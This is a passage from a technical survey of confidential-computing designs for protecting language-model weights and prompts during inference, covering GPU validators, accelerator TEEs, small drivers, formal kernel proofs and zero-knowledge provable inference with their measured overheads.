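Honeycomb trusts GPU memory because modern GPUs usually have it in the same package as the processor. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) finds the same assumption in Graviton, an earlier design. Honeycomb was tested on an RX 6900 XT, whose memory chips sit separately on the card, so the assumption fits that GPU less well than an H100, whose memory is in the package.

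### Honeycomb's speed

Mai and colleagues tested Honeycomb on 23 applications, including physics simulations, image recognition, edge detection and two language models. Running times ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer than on AMD's normal software. Some programs ran faster because Honeycomb's replacement for the user-side driver is simpler.

Of the two language models, BERT, which analyses text, took 2% longer, and NanoGPT, a program for training small GPT models, took no longer than normal. Both spend most of their time on matrix multiplications, which the validator could approve unchanged. BERT needed no added checks, and NanoGPT needed 44, in sorting code that accounted for less than 0.02% of its running time.

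Both models are tiny by current standards, with 110 million and 124 million weights. The BERT test processed one input in a single pass, and the NanoGPT test measured training. Neither involved a paged KV cache or a server handling many conversations at once, so the 2% figure is weak evidence about a modern inference service.

Validation is quick and happens once, when an application loads. The slowest GPU kernel to check took about 30 milliseconds, and all of NanoGPT's kernels together took 162 milliseconds.

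Launching an empty GPU kernel took 13.15 microseconds on Linux and 25.06 on Honeycomb. In matrix multiplication tests, Honeycomb added about 8 microseconds per launch. At that rate, an engine that launched 300 GPU kernels per token would take 2.4 milliseconds longer per token if none of the delay overlapped with other work. For a large model that takes 50 milliseconds per token, that is a slowdown of about 5%. As with GPU-CC, small models would slow down by a larger percentage.

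Encrypted copying was also slow. In a test that sent data to the GPU and back, Honeycomb reached 2.20 GB per second, compared with 10.63 for AMD's software. Honeycomb was slower because one processor core did all the encryption. A search program that copied data back and forth 108,000 times ran 42% slower with encryption. As with GPU-CC, the slowdown would matter most for a server that often swaps weights or KV caches.

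Honeycomb makes sharing data between two protected applications much faster. Since the validator has checked every GPU kernel, the applications can exchange plaintext inside GPU memory instead of encrypting it and sending it through the CPU. In a two-stage image program, this cut the time per frame from 18.6 to 0.68 milliseconds.

Developers also have to describe the conditions for each GPU kernel. NanoGPT needed 1,529 of them, although a script wrote many of the routine ones. Changing PyTorch to load the validated kernels was harder, so the researchers changed the software beneath it instead.

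### The objection about paged caches

*PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on faster encrypted transfers, argues that Honeycomb has "substantial performance overhead" because it needs extra checks for indirect accesses like `a[b[i]]`, and notes that vLLM uses such accesses heavily. If this is right, Honeycomb's good results on BERT are weak evidence of how it would perform in a real serving engine.

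The objection is right about what the tests left out. But Tan and colleagues didn't run Honeycomb or measure the checks, and Mai and colleagues have not published a reply. Other measurements suggest that the overhead depends mainly on where the checks are placed.

The closest example in Honeycomb's tests is a molecular simulation called lavaMD. One of its GPU kernels looks up a starting position in memory and steps through the data from there. Checking every step made the program 19% slower. Moving the check outside the inner loop, so that it ran once per starting position, eliminated the slowdown.

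A paged cache allows the same improvement. Once a GPU kernel has checked that block 803 exists, it can safely access every position inside the block. If an attention head stores 128 numbers per token, a 16-token block holds 2,048 numbers of key data, and one check could cover them all. Honeycomb's validator could not yet confirm that a check outside the loop was sufficient. Mai and colleagues left that to future work, and adding it would make the trusted validator larger.

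Guardian uses a cruder method, adding instructions that restrict every memory access in a GPU kernel. It gives each application one continuous partition of GPU memory whose size is a power of two. Two simple instructions before each access force the address into the right partition. The first keeps only the part of the address that gives a position within the partition, and the second adds the partition's starting point. A wrong address can therefore damage the application's own data but cannot reach another application's.

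Pavlidakis and colleagues found that Guardian slowed programs that use PyTorch and Caffe, an older machine-learning library, by 4% to 12%, with an average of 9%. Comparing each address with stored limits instead caused a 1.7-fold slowdown. Honeycomb would need to restrict only the accesses that it couldn't prove safe, so adding Guardian's method to it might slow programs by less than 9%. The tested programs weren't modern language-model servers, though, and Guardian still trusts NVIDIA's driver.

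The nearest measurement of a paged cache comes from *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They built a debugging tool that checks KV cache accesses in vLLM and SGLang, and tested it on an H100. The tool checks that each block number is valid, as Honeycomb would have to, and also that the block belongs to the right conversation and contains initialised data.

| Model and prompts | Increase in time per token, vLLM | Increase in time per token, SGLang |
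|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 14B, ordinary prompts (average) | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary prompts | 83–267% | 102–253% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, long prompts (16 requests per second) | 655% | 984% |

The small model slowed down so much because the tool does a lot of CPU work at every step, and the model normally needs only about 1.7 milliseconds per token. Long prompts made the slowdown worse because the tool checks every position that a step uses. With the 14-billion-weight model, the same kind of work was a small part of each step.

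These results don't show how much Honeycomb would slow vLLM, because Cheong and colleagues used different hardware and a tool with more demanding checks. But they make it unlikely that checking block numbers alone would severely slow a large model. Tan and colleagues' concern is more plausible for small models and long prompts. Someone would need to run a current engine through Honeycomb's validator to settle the question.

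Checking block numbers would protect other applications but would not separate the conversations within one server. Their cache blocks are all in the same private region, so Honeycomb would allow a GPU kernel to read a block from the wrong conversation. Cheong and colleagues collected 29 past cache bugs in vLLM and SGLang and found eight new ones. In one old vLLM bug, unused rows in a batch wrote into blocks belonging to other requests, which changed 30 of 64 answers. A bug like that could expose the hospital's prompts even if the driver were perfectly confined.

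### Honeycomb on NVIDIA hardware

Honeycomb relies on AMD's openness. Its validator interprets AMD's machine code, and Mai and colleagues used the driver's source code to design its monitor. NVIDIA documents PTX, an intermediate language for GPU kernels, but publishes far less detail about the machine code its GPUs run. Guardian works on PTX, which is available even for NVIDIA's closed libraries. A validator that checked PTX would have to trust NVIDIA's closed software to translate the approved PTX correctly into machine code.

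The driver's monitor would be even harder to adapt. With GPU-CC on, the kernel-mode driver encrypts its commands to the GSP, so a monitor beneath the driver would intercept only ciphertext. It would need the keys and a description of every command, and NVIDIA has not published those descriptions. It would also have to track page-table changes made through copy engines, on all eight GPUs and across the connections between them.

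AMD's data-centre GPUs would be more practical for testing the design on a large model. Their closed firmware would still be in the TCB, because Honeycomb relies on the hardware to check AMD's signature on the firmware and doesn't inspect the firmware itself.

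## Moving the trust boundary into the accelerator

A developer could also leave the driver and Linux unchanged but encrypt the weights so that only the accelerator (a GPU or another chip built for AI arithmetic) can decrypt them. The host's software would then carry only encrypted weights. A hostile host could still refuse to run the model, but it couldn't read the weights.

### One TEE or two

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to use an accelerator that has its own TEE. With two TEEs, software in a CPU TEE decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. NVIDIA's GPU-CC works this way. With a single TEE, only the accelerator can use the key, and the CPU's software is a "router" for data it cannot read.

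A single TEE would remove most of the software counted earlier from the TCB for the weights. The count for one NVIDIA server was 3.23 million lines. Only about 86,000 of those, PyTorch's GPU code, run on the GPU, so moving the rest outside the TCB would cut the count by 97%. That figure overstates the reduction, because the count omits the GPU firmware and NVIDIA's closed GPU kernels, both of which would stay in the TCB. The developer would also have to trust the compiler that prepares the GPU kernels, though it could run on the developer's own machine.

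### The protocol

In the earlier example of a developer and a hospital, a single-TEE service would work roughly like this:

1. The accelerator signs a report that identifies its firmware, and the developer and the hospital both check it.
2. Each of them agrees on a separate secret key with the accelerator. Their messages pass through the host, which cannot work out the keys.
3. The host's driver copies the encrypted weights into the accelerator's memory. The accelerator blocks the host from that memory, checks that nobody has altered the weights, and decrypts them.
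4. The accelerator checks that the commands queued by the driver are the ones the model needs.
5. The accelerator runs the model and encrypts the result with the hospital's key before the host can reach it.

GPU-CC already handles much of the first three steps. The last two are harder because the driver normally decides where everything goes in memory and in what order jobs run, and in this design the driver may be hostile.

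*GUARDAIN* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues) illustrates the danger with a small job that copies two matrices to the accelerator, multiplies them and copies the product back. A hostile driver could place the output buffer on top of the weights, so that the job copies back the weights as if they were the product. It could also add a task that copies the weights into the output, or change an address so that a task runs a different program.

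Encrypting the output doesn't stop these attacks, because the accelerator would encrypt the stolen weights for whoever sent the prompt. A dishonest cloud company could send a prompt itself and decrypt what came back.

*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2022) points out a gap in GuardNN, an earlier accelerator design that removes the CPU from the TCB. An attacker who controls the CPU can still change the order of GuardNN's instructions, so the design doesn't guarantee correct results.

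### Where tokenising, sampling and batching would run

A serving engine normally splits prompts into tokens on the CPU. If the CPU is untrusted, the user's own computer has to do this. In Dhar and colleagues' design, the user's browser tokenises the prompt and encrypts the tokens.

The model's raw output is a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one token using those scores. Dhar and colleagues' accelerator encrypts the scores for the user, so the user's computer would have to pick the token and send it back. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per score, the user would download 256 KB for each token of the answer. A network round trip of 50 milliseconds per token would add 25 seconds to a 500-token answer. Users could also learn more about the model from the full scores than from the chosen tokens, which a developer with secret weights may not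 want.

Sampling on the accelerator avoids both problems. Engines on ordinary GPUs can already do this and copy back only the chosen token's ID. The sampling code would then be part of the TCB, but it is short.

Batching is harder to move. An engine adds new conversations to a batch and removes finished ones, so the command stream changes from step to step and the developer cannot approve a fixed list of commands in advance. The scheduler needs only the lengths of the conversations and when they end, not their contents. An untrusted host could therefore run it, but the accelerator would have to check that every KV cache block belongs to the right conversation, as Cheong and colleagues' debugging tool does.

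The alternative is to bring back a CPU TEE for these jobs but keep the accelerator's driver outside it. Vaswani and colleagues suggest an SGX enclave that decrypts the data, prepares it and re-encrypts it for the accelerator. The TCB for prompts would then include the enclave but not Linux.

### Graviton's changes to the command processor

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposes taking control of page tables away from the driver by changing the GPU's command processor, which reads commands from the queues and passes them to the rest of the chip. The driver would still choose where to put data, but it could update the page tables only through the command processor.

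The command processor keeps a record of which application owns each 4 KB page of protected memory. It does not map one application's page into another's address space, and it wipes pages before reuse. It will not take a page from a running application unless the request carries a code that only that application could have produced. The record is stored in memory that neither the host nor GPU programs can access, and it takes up about 12 MB for a GPU with 6 GB of memory.

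The application also encrypts and numbers its commands, so the host cannot drop, repeat or reorder any without detection. Only trusted software can write commands, so the GPU doesn't have to check whether they are reasonable. That software must run somewhere safe, either in a CPU TEE such as SGX or on the customer's premises. Graviton on a cloud server therefore needs two TEEs, but the CPU's TEE needs to hold only the application and the CUDA runtime, which leaves the driver, the operating system and the hypervisor outside the TCB.

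Volos and colleagues couldn't alter NVIDIA's command processor, so they imitated the new commands in software on a GTX Titan Black, a consumer card. They also didn't run the application and runtime in SGX. Their tests covered a small image classifier, a network that compresses images of handwritten digits, and an options-pricing program.

Training the classifier took 53% longer with the emulated hardware. Most of the delay came from decrypting commands in software, which took 3 microseconds per launch. A hardware engine would need about 0.03 microseconds. Using that estimate reduced the classifier's overhead to 17%. The overhead was 33% for the digit network and 26% for options pricing.

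Encrypted copying was also slow, with 64 MB taking 177 milliseconds to move instead of 11. At that rate, loading 50 GB of weights onto one GPU would take over two minutes, which is tolerable for a server that loads a model once but not for one that often swaps models.

*Telekine*, by Hunt, Jia and colleagues, criticizes proposals for GPU TEEs for failing to deal with side channels, and demonstrates an attack to show how serious the problem is. Volos and colleagues had excluded side channels from their threat model. The criticism matters for any design that leaves scheduling to an untrusted driver, because the driver can often see when jobs start and finish.

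### Graphcore's IPU and the fixed schedule

Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU) avoids much of the command problem because its compiled program contains the whole computation, whereas a GPU relies on the host's software to direct the work as it runs. The version that Vaswani and colleagues used has 1,472 small cores, each with its own memory, for a total of about 900 MB on the chip. The compiler decides in advance what each core does, where its data goes and when data moves.

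Vaswani and colleagues, from Microsoft and Graphcore, added three pieces of hardware:

- A trusted mode blocks the host from the IPU's memory and settings. The only way out is a reset, which wipes the memory and keys.
- Encryption engines on the chip decrypt incoming data and encrypt outgoing data at the full speed of the PCIe link.
- A separate security chip on the board signs attestation reports, receives the keys and starts the job.

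The additions to the IPU take up less than 1% of the chip. Data arrives in encrypted pieces of up to 1 KB, each with a number that encodes its place in the sequence. The receiving core checks this number against the expected one, so it can detect whether the host has repeated or reordered the pieces.

For a training job, the developer compiles and encrypts the program on a trusted machine and uploads it. The data owners upload their data in encrypted form. Each party checks the attestation report, releases a key to the security chip, and can then go offline.

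This removes the CPU and all the host's software, including the driver, from the TCB. The compiler stays in the TCB because a faulty one could build the wrong computation. Parties who distrust each other can each compile the program and compare the results. The prototype's TCB also includes the firmware of a second control chip on the board and the wires between the chips.

The researchers trained three versions of ResNet, a family of image classifiers, on one IPU. The overhead was 58% for the smallest, ResNet-20, and 3% for the largest, ResNet-110, which took 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089. Nearly all of the overhead came from setting up the encryption engines, and the encrypted transfers accounted for 1.3% of it. The set-up time would be negligible in a job that runs for days.

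A large language model would be much harder to support. If all the weights had to stay on the chips, a model with 400 GB of weights would need about 445 of these IPUs. The prototype supports only one and doesn't encrypt links between IPUs. It also doesn't yet check the program's fingerprint after decrypting it. Vaswani and colleagues left inference for future work.

### GuardAIn's changes to firmware

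GuardAIn, a design by Dhar and colleagues, needs no new hardware. Most of the team worked at Huawei's research centre in Zurich, and they could modify the firmware of the company's Ascend 910A. They added about 2,000 lines of code across the firmware, the driver and the software that connects PyTorch to the chip.

The Ascend has 32 cores for AI arithmetic and four general-purpose cores, which GuardAIn uses for encryption. When the host orders the chip to run a model, the firmware does the following:

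1. It removes the host's access to the weights, the prompt and the working memory. If this fails, it stops.
2. It checks the address of each task's program against a list that the user has approved, and checks the programs and their order against codes from the model's owner.
3. It decrypts the weights and the prompt and runs the model.
4. It encrypts the scores for the user and gives the host access to the encrypted result.

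The weights stay decrypted and locked between prompts, so the chip decrypts them only once. The firmware also rejects an output buffer that overlaps memory already in use and blocks debugging commands that could read the chip's memory.

Dhar and colleagues don't describe a similar check on the addresses of each program's inputs, so it is unclear what would stop a hostile driver from pointing an approved program at the wrong data, for example by making a copying program read the weights. They also exclude bugs in the model's own programs that could copy weights into the output. The host can still see the model's structure, though not its weights.

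GuardAIn removes the host's Linux from the TCB, but the TCB still includes the minimal Linux kernel that the Ascend's control processor runs as part of its firmware. A developer who wants to avoid trusting Linux would also have to check what the accelerator runs.

The tests used language models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. For the Llama models, GuardAIn generally added less than 0.1% to inference time. For the smallest model, GPT-Neo, it added 16% with a 50-token input and 0.9% with a 2,000-token one. Loading GPT-Neo took 0.17 seconds longer, an increase of 50–71%.

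The low overhead is plausible, since only the prompt and the scores cross the boundary once the weights are in place. But every inference test processed one request at a time on one chip. GuardAIn doesn't support several users at once, because a malicious model owner could work with one user to copy another user's data into the first user's output.

Spreading a model over several chips would also be difficult. Ascend chips exchange data at up to 60 GB per second, but the four general-purpose cores encrypt at most 6.1 GB per second, and only about 1.6 GB per second for large blocks. Dhar and colleagues conclude that encrypting this traffic fast enough would require dedicated hardware. Blackwell already encrypts its links between GPUs, so a chip maker can remove this obstacle.

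| Design | What changed | What leaves the TCB | Workloads tested | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton | GPU command processor, imitated in software | Driver, operating system and hypervisor | Small image networks and options pricing | 17–33% |
| IPU extensions | Trusted mode, encryption engines and a security chip | The CPU and all host software | Training of ResNet-20, 56 and 110 | 3–58% |
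| GuardAIn | Firmware | The CPU and all host software | Language models up to 13 billion weights | Under 0.1% for most Llama tests; 0.9–16% for GPT-Neo |

### Why data-centre GPUs still use two TEEs

None of NVIDIA's current confidential computing products offers the single-TEE design. Gu and colleagues write that GPU-CC "cannot operate independently" and must work with a CVM. Confidential Bare Metal drops the virtual machine but keeps Linux and the driver in the TCB. Google's first confidential TPU system also relies on an AMD host.

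Part of the reason is how NVIDIA built the feature. Vaswani and colleagues note that the GPU's kernel-mode driver attests the GPU and sets up the encrypted channel, so the driver needs a CPU TEE that can hold a full operating system. NVIDIA could move those two jobs elsewhere, but the firmware would also have to take over or check the driver's decisions about memory and scheduling. Existing applications and serving engines are built to work with plaintext on the CPU, so many would need changes.

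Outsiders can't easily move the trust boundary into an accelerator without the chip maker's help. Volos and colleagues had to emulate the hardware they proposed, while the IPU and Ascend prototypes involved people who worked for the chip's maker. Mai and colleagues chose a software design for Honeycomb partly because new hardware takes a long time to reach production. GuardAIn shows that firmware changes can be enough on some chips, but NVIDIA's GPUs accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

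### Trusting closed firmware and a signing key

A single TEE would replace a large host stack, most of which anyone can inspect, with firmware that usually only its maker can inspect. NVIDIA customers wouldn't have to trust anyone new, because GPU-CC already depends on NVIDIA's firmware and signing key. But the firmware would have more to do, and a mistake in it would be easier to exploit. Today the driver runs inside the CVM and is trusted. With a single TEE, the driver would be untrusted, so the firmware would have to treat any command from it as a possible attack.

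The developer would also lose some control. They can remove an unused feature from Linux or fix a flaw in it the same day, but they have to wait for the vendor to fix firmware.

Anyone who controlled the signing key could approve firmware that leaks weights. The developer can refuse to release the key that decrypts the weights to an unfamiliar firmware version, but malicious firmware might identify itself as a different version. A malicious second-stage bootloader could do this in the IPU design, where the main defence is that the chip runs only bootloaders signed by Graphcore. Vaswani and colleagues describe a stronger design that creates the identity keys in the first-stage bootloader, but that code is permanent, so nobody could correct a mistake in it.

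Chip makers can at least limit which device secrets they know. The security chip in Graphcore's IPU generates its own secret the first time it starts and never reveals it, even to Graphcore, so someone who stole Graphcore's records couldn't use them to impersonate a particular device.

There is little public evidence that any accelerator's firmware is free of serious flaws. Dhar and colleagues call their own security analysis informal, and Vaswani and colleagues left a thorough attempt to break the IPU's protection to future work. NVIDIA has said it writes some security-critical firmware in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for mathematical proof. SPARK's tools can prove, for example, that a program never writes past the end of a buffer. Because the H100's firmware is closed, customers can't see which parts use SPARK or check the proofs.

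Even a complete proof of that kind wouldn't show that the firmware keeps the weights secret, since a program can send them to the host without any memory error. Somebody would have to state the secrecy rule precisely and prove that the code follows it. The four rules Volos and colleagues give for Graviton are a starting point. One is that a page belonging to one application can never appear in another's address space. The code that enforces such rules could be small enough to prove correct if the vendor kept it separate from the tens of megabytes of other firmware on the GPU.

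## Writing and proving a small inference stack

A developer can replace software on the host without waiting for the chip maker. One small company has written GPU drivers in a few thousand lines of code, and other groups have proved that particular inference programs or GPU kernels behave as specified. None of these projects yet provides a small, proved system that can serve a 400-billion-weight model on eight GPUs.

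### tinygrad's drivers

tinygrad is an open-source machine-learning library from tiny corp, George Hotz's company. It can run some AMD and NVIDIA GPUs without the vendor's kernel-mode or user-mode driver. On an AMD card, the operator unloads AMD's driver from Linux, and tinygrad's own driver takes over inside the Python process that runs the model. It maps the GPU's control registers into that process, loads the firmware, builds page tables and creates command queues. tiny corp first wrote it for a consumer card, the RX 7900 XTX, and later wrote a similar driver for NVIDIA GPUs.

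tinygrad's drivers have a few thousand lines of Python, not counting register definitions generated by scripts, while NVIDIA's open kernel modules have 935,000 lines. tinygrad avoids much of this code by supporting fewer cards, leaving out display support and not isolating different users' programs from each other. A server that runs one model in its own virtual machine doesn't need the missing features.

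In the earlier count for one NVIDIA server, using a small engine and a small OS kernel still left 1.91 million lines of code. A 5,000-line driver would reduce that to about 981,000, 94% of them in PyTorch. tinygrad also replaces PyTorch, with far less code. But it needs a Python interpreter, and it compiles its own GPU kernels, so the guest must contain a compiler unless the developer prepares the GPU kernels in advance.

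The firmware remains part of the trusted code because both vendors' GPUs accept only signed images. The small stack's driver is easier to audit than the vendor's, but it has just as much power, including the ability to read the weights.

A small driver would also make it easier to replace Linux. tinygrad's driver mainly needs access to the GPU's registers and some memory that stays at a fixed physical address. A small OS kernel could provide both more easily than the many Linux functions that NVIDIA's driver calls.

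Confidential mode would take more work because the driver would also have to handle GPU-CC's keys and encryption. NVIDIA's open modules show how to negotiate the keys, but the code that prepares protected launches is closed.

Speed comparisons with tinygrad are hard to interpret because it replaces the vendor's tuned GPU kernels as well as the driver. If it runs a model slowly, the slowness may come from the kernels rather than the driver.

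### Recording the driver's work

Heejin Park and Felix Xiaozhu Lin's GPUReplay (2022) removes the driver from the running system. A neural network with fixed input sizes makes the driver do nearly the same work on every run. Park and Lin ran each network once with the full GPU software and recorded how the driver used the GPU's registers and memory. A small program called the replayer then repeats those steps with new inputs.

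The replayer is a 50 KB executable. It ran 33 neural networks on the small GPUs built into phone chips and similar devices, and its startup was up to a hundred times faster than the full software's.

In 2023 Park and Lin adapted the method to TrustZone, the TEE on Arm processors. The recording has to match the phone's GPU, but installing the full GPU software in the TEE to make it would add the code the method is meant to keep out. Instead, a cloud server runs the software and sends its GPU commands over the network to the phone's TEE, which carries them out on the phone's GPU. Afterwards, the phone needs only the recording and the replayer. The phone's owner still has to trust the server, because a malicious recording could make the GPU copy private data.

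A replayer might be able to handle a language model's token generation, even though conversations grow and batches change, by working the way serving engines already do with CUDA graphs. An engine can record one graph for each of several batch sizes, while the GPU kernels read the conversation lengths and KV cache tables from memory. The developer would have to make new recordings whenever the model, GPU or firmware changed.

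GPU-CC is a bigger obstacle, because the GPU would reject commands recorded in an earlier session. The replayer would have to negotiate new keys and re-encrypt each recorded command. It would become a small driver, though one with a fixed list of commands.

### Proofs about an inference service

Daniel Kang's research group instead set out to prove that an inference program handles private data properly. Kang describes two systems under the name Confine. Verity is a service designed for verification, and Bastion proves a property of an existing program without changing it.

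Verity runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. Verity's main guarantee is that every successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns only through the requesting client's encrypted channel. Verity also verifies the model's calculations and how the service creates worker processes and reuses private memory.

Verity's guarantee is stronger than memory safety. Suppose the hospital's first request leaves a patient's data in the KV cache, and a second request reads it. Every read could use a valid address, so a memory-safety proof would still hold, but the second answer might reveal the first patient's data, which Verity's guarantee rules out.

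Bastion presents a proof about the executable compiled from llama2.c, a short C program by Andrej Karpathy that runs Llama 2 models. The proof shows that the program cannot create, change or delete files, and that it can write output only to one private pipe, a channel to another program. This holds for any weights in the supported Llama-2-7B layout, so an attacker can't use specially chosen weights to make the program save prompts to disk. Because the proof is about the compiled program, a compiler bug can't invalidate it. Bastion does not prove that the model's answers are correct.

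Both systems rely on attestation to show that the server is running the proved program. The client therefore has to trust the TEE hardware, its own list of approved software and the formal model behind the proof.

With Bastion, the client must also trust the program that reads from the pipe and, in an ordinary CVM, the guest's OS kernel. Even if a proof shows that llama2.c never writes a prompt to a file, the OS kernel can still read the prompt in memory.

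llama2.c runs on a CPU, so Bastion says nothing about a GPU driver. Verity probably runs on a CPU too. To prove how a model behaves on an NVIDIA GPU, the researchers would need a formal description of the closed firmware and user-mode driver, or would have to assume that both work correctly.

Neither program is close to production speed. Karpathy reported about four tokens per second for the 7B model on a 96-thread server. In Wang and colleagues' test, one H100 serving many requests produced about 1,459 tokens per second with Mistral-7B, a model of similar size. llama2.c handles one conversation at a time and lacks the batching and cache management that make a serving engine fast and complicated.

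### Proofs about GPU kernels

The GPU kernels are easier to isolate. Each one reads some arrays, performs a calculation and writes the result, so a developer can state what it should do without describing the whole server.

TensorLean, from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, proves that GPU kernels match a mathematical specification. It works on PTX, NVIDIA's intermediate language, and uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, describes a process that works roughly as follows:

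1. The developer writes down the intended calculation in Lean, leaving the kernel's source code unchanged.
2. The usual compiler turns the source into PTX, and TensorLean reads it with a 1,800-line parser.
3. TensorLean works out which memory accesses must happen before others. It uses this order to prove that the kernel finishes and that no two threads interfere with each other's data.
4. Without such interference, the result doesn't depend on the order in which the threads run. TensorLean can therefore derive one formula for the final contents of memory.
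5. Lean and two automated solvers check that formula against the specification.

A successful proof also shows that the kernel changes no memory outside its intended output. TensorLean first proves that the formula is correct in exact arithmetic, then bounds how far rounding can move the result, so a slightly wrong formula can't pass as rounding error.

The researchers checked 149 kernel instances, including all the kernels in three versions of FlashAttention, a widely used library for one of the most computationally demanding parts of a language model. They proved 83 correct. The other 66 led them to 38 bugs, 23 of them in FlashAttention. Nineteen bugs involved memory access and five involved reading uninitialised memory, though a bug can belong to several categories. One bug in FlashAttention-4 had never appeared in 17,760 test runs because it depended on the timing of different threads.

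Some of these bugs could affect secrecy as well as correctness. For example, a kernel that reads uninitialised memory might pick up data from an earlier request. But most of them are probably a greater risk to correctness than to secrecy.

The specifications totalled 10,278 lines, compared with 151,285 lines of kernel source, so reviewers have much less to check. They also have to trust TensorLean's description of PTX, its parser, Lean and the two solvers. TensorLean's proof doesn't cover NVIDIA's closed software, which translates the PTX into the GPU's machine code.

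cuda-oxide has a narrower aim. It lets programmers write GPU kernels in Rust, and a preview released in November 2026 adds proofs in Lean. Pasham (2026), in *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust*, explains that Rust checks a GPU kernel as though one thread were running it, while the GPU runs thousands. The new proofs cover three dangers:

- a thread reads or writes beyond the end of an array
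- one thread reads shared data while another is changing it
- some threads wait for others that have already stopped

These proofs don't show that the calculation is right, so a kernel that subtracts two numbers instead of adding them would pass. cuda-oxide does the checking before the program runs, so the finished kernel needs no extra checks, and Pasham reports 2.118 quadrillion operations per second on a B200. Honeycomb's validator, by contrast, turns some conditions into checks at launch. Pasham warns that the preview lacks some instructions and probably has some errors in the proof system itself.

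### A correct kernel under a hostile driver

Even a perfect GPU kernel doesn't limit the driver that launches it. Suppose TensorLean proves that a kernel multiplies matrix *A* by matrix *B* and writes only to the output buffer. A hostile driver could put the identity matrix, which leaves other matrices unchanged, in place of *A* and the weights in place of *B*:

identity matrix × weights = weights

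The kernel would then copy the weights into the output buffer while following its specification exactly. The driver could also skip the kernel and use a copy engine to move the weights.

The driver can also break the proof's assumptions. For cuda-oxide, Rust prevents a program from passing overlapping buffers to a kernel when one of them is for output. But a driver that controls the page tables could map two apparently separate buffers to the same memory.

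To protect the weights, a developer would need to combine the kernel proofs with control over the driver's page tables, launches and copies. Honeycomb and GuardAIn try to provide parts of that control.

### Proving the answer instead of the stack

Cryptography can let someone check an answer without trusting any of the software that produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone can check without repeating the calculation or seeing its secret inputs.

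Checking can be much cheaper than calculating. Suppose a server claims that multiplying two matrices, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. The user can choose a random column of numbers *r* and check whether:

*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

If *C* is wrong and the user picks *r* from a large enough range, *C* almost always fails this test. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes about 550 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 200 million. FlashProve uses more complex tests built on similar ideas and also hides the weights.

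The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint tied to one exact set of weights. For each request, a program called the prover creates a proof that those weights produced the answer. The user checks the proof against the commitment.

This removes the driver, Linux, the serving engine and even the GPU from the TCB for that guarantee. If a faulty driver changed the result of a matrix multiplication, the prover would have only a negligible probability of producing a valid proof of the wrong answer. The user still has to trust the verifier, the cryptographic assumptions and whoever says the commitment belongs to the right model.

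FlashProve does not protect the weights or prompts from the server. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the prover keeps the weights in the host's memory and moves them through the GPU in pieces. The TCB for secrecy still includes all the software that can read that memory, and now also includes the prover.

The researchers proved in Lean that the protocol reveals nothing about the weights. But Pogorelec notes that the prover itself is not formally verified, so a bug in it could put secret information into a proof. The proofs also take up 18.78 MB per request, while the answer may be only a few kilobytes, and an intruder could try to hide stolen weights in that traffic. RAND's rule that the TEE should output only the model's response would exclude the proofs.

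### What FlashProve costs to run

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion for each token. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve would take about nine seconds at its best rate.

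That rate requires a batch. In *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, Razzaq (2026) reports 17.41 tokens per second for a single request and 111.23 for a batch of 24. At those rates, a full request of 1,024 tokens would take about a minute on its own, and a batch of 24 such requests would take nearly four minutes. FlashProve creates proofs afterwards, so the user can see the answer before the proof is ready. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary CPU.

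Proving with FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model in vLLM, and about 94 times as much when vLLM is busiest. These ratios are approximate because FlashProve uses four bits per weight and vLLM uses eight.

A service could reduce the cost by proving a random sample of its answers. If it proved 1% of them, GPU use would rise by 72–94% instead of 7,200–9,400%. The provider would have to fix its answers before learning which ones the user would check. Suppose it secretly used a cheaper model for one answer in ten. The chance of catching it would be:

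1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.01)^*n*

Here *n* is the number of answers. After 1,000 answers the chance would be 63%, and after 5,000 it would be over 99%. This would work well against a provider that regularly cuts costs, but poorly against an attacker who changes one important answer.

FlashProve also limits each request to 1,024 tokens, which is too short for a long medical record or most programming work. Another company, Attestable, announced a system in August with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes its results as an alpha test on one H100, with matrix multiplications restricted to whole numbers. Attestable calls both the token limit and that restriction temporary.

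In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) called such proofs infeasible for large models. By November, model size was no longer the obstacle, but proving every answer is still too expensive for most services.

| System | Model | Hardware | Guarantee | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verity | Qwen3-0.6B | Probably CPU | Correct answers that reach only the right client | Very small model |
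| Bastion | Llama-2-7B layout | CPU | No file changes, and output only to one pipe | One conversation at a time |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | GPU to prove, CPU to check | The committed model produced the answer | 1,024 tokens and 72–94 times the GPU time |
| vLLM | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | Eight H100s | None | Large trusted stack |

### The cost of proof before AI

Formal verification has usually taken much more work than writing the software. The seL4 proofs, completed in 2009, took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of C. At the same rate, verifying NVIDIA's open kernel modules would take more than 2,100 person-years.

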